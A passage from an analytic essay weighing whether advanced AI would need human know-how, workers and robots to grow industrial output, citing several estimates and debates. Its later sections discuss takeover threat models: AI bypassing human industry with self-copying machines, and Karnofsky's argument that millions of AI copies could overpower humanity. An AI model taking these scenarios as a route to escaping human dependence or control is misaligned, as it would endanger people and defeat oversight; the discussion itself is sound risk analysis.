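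The idea is useful because the AI would have to supply all the specialist knowledge. It would work best where the right action is easy to describe and the result is visible on camera, as in replacing a part or wiring a plug. Forging iron would be harder. An adviser talking to Thwaites as he worked could have told him to use more air, but could not have given him a smith's manual skill, and a camera can't detect the smell of a furnace.

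Davidson and Hadshar expect very fast industrial growth to come in three stages, starting with AI-directed labour, followed by fully automated robot factories and then machines built at the scale of atoms. They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. More productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, which multiplies to twelve and is rounded down to ten. Much of the first two gains would come from closing the gap between average and excellent workers or firms, and AI advice might close only part of it. The customer-support assistant raised the output of less skilled workers by only 30%, though it used a much older model.

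Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such an arrangement would need. Cotra thinks millions of robots might need only thousands of people to do the odd jobs that the robots can't. Lee thinks these jobs would take far more people because they are scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that its machines can't.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population, and Lee did not dispute it. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, count the people and machines in it, and track how the number shrinks. They would first have to decide where the chain ends, since a chip plant needs lorry drivers and the drivers need food and hospitals.

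A fall in the number of people an AI relied on would not necessarily mean that it had acquired the missing know-how. An AI that relied on 1,000 people, each the only one able to repair a particular machine, could depend more on human know-how than one that relied on a million labourers it could instruct by earpiece.

### Enough robots

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which could do little useful work. If much more capable robots created enormous demand at the end of 2027, they think factories could plausibly be making five to ten million a year three years later. The main limits are the time it takes to build factories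 and the supply of precision gears for the joints.

If production reached ten million a year and then doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million about six years after the demand began and a billion after about nine, which is faster than Lee expects. But the annual doubling is an assumption, and Lee's worry about durability applies to it, because factories that mostly replace worn-out robots add few new ones.

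Binder is more optimistic about what would follow. Using American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he calculated that physical output could double roughly every year if robots replaced the workers, once the economy had built enough robots to get started. The calculation assumes that AI can already do the work. The tables record what a chip plant spends on equipment, but not how to make that equipment.

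Binder also argues that a few jobs that resist automation would not stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This holds if the remaining task is carrying boxes, but learning to adjust the optics of a lithography machine would take the freed workers years of training, perhaps from teachers who were already fully occupied.

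### Bypassing today's industries

An advanced AI might not need to learn how today's industries work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that AI could use humans' computers, factories and DNA laboratories until it developed something better. Cotra also takes the possibility seriously. She imagines very intelligent systems directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves.

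If that happened, the chip workers' tacit knowledge might stop mattering, much as digital camera makers never had to learn Polaroid's film chemistry. Living things are evidence that small self-copying factories are physically possible. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, but concede that flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy.

Lee replies that living organisms are too complex for anyone, however intelligent, to predict in detail, so the AI would need slow and error-prone experiments. In his review of the book for Understanding AI, he finds a tension between two of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims. They say that developers can't predict what they will get because they grow AI models rather than design them, but they also guess that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to work out the secrets of DNA.

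Lee's argument about know-how is the stronger one in this exchange. A new technology starts with no experienced workers, so the AI would have to develop know-how from scratch instead of using what some people already have. But the experiments could be faster than he implies. Some bacteria divide within hours, a laboratory can test many variants at once, and brewers made good use of yeast long before anyone understood it. Lee thinks that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way to make the bypass work, but that it might take decades.

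### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI with roughly human abilities could rival humanity through numbers alone. He assumes that training the first such model takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computers used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, or about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

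The figures are rough assumptions about a model that might exist around 2036, but large numbers of copies are plausible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that around 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025.

Karnofsky was writing about whether AI could overpower humanity, and he assumed each copy had the abilities of a skilled remote worker. The 300 million identical copies would begin with the productive know-how of one, but they could then specialise. If they were divided evenly among the million combinations of industry and occupation that Hidalgo imagines, each combination would have 300 copies, and they could read every manual and repair log much faster than people could.

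After that they would need access to the work itself. The 300 copies assigned to a candy factory's chemistry would have to share its equipment and human chemists. If one technician knows how to fix a rare fault, all 300 can watch her through a camera, but they would still have to wait for the fault to occur. They could learn sooner only if someone gave them a spare machine so they could cause the fault deliberately.
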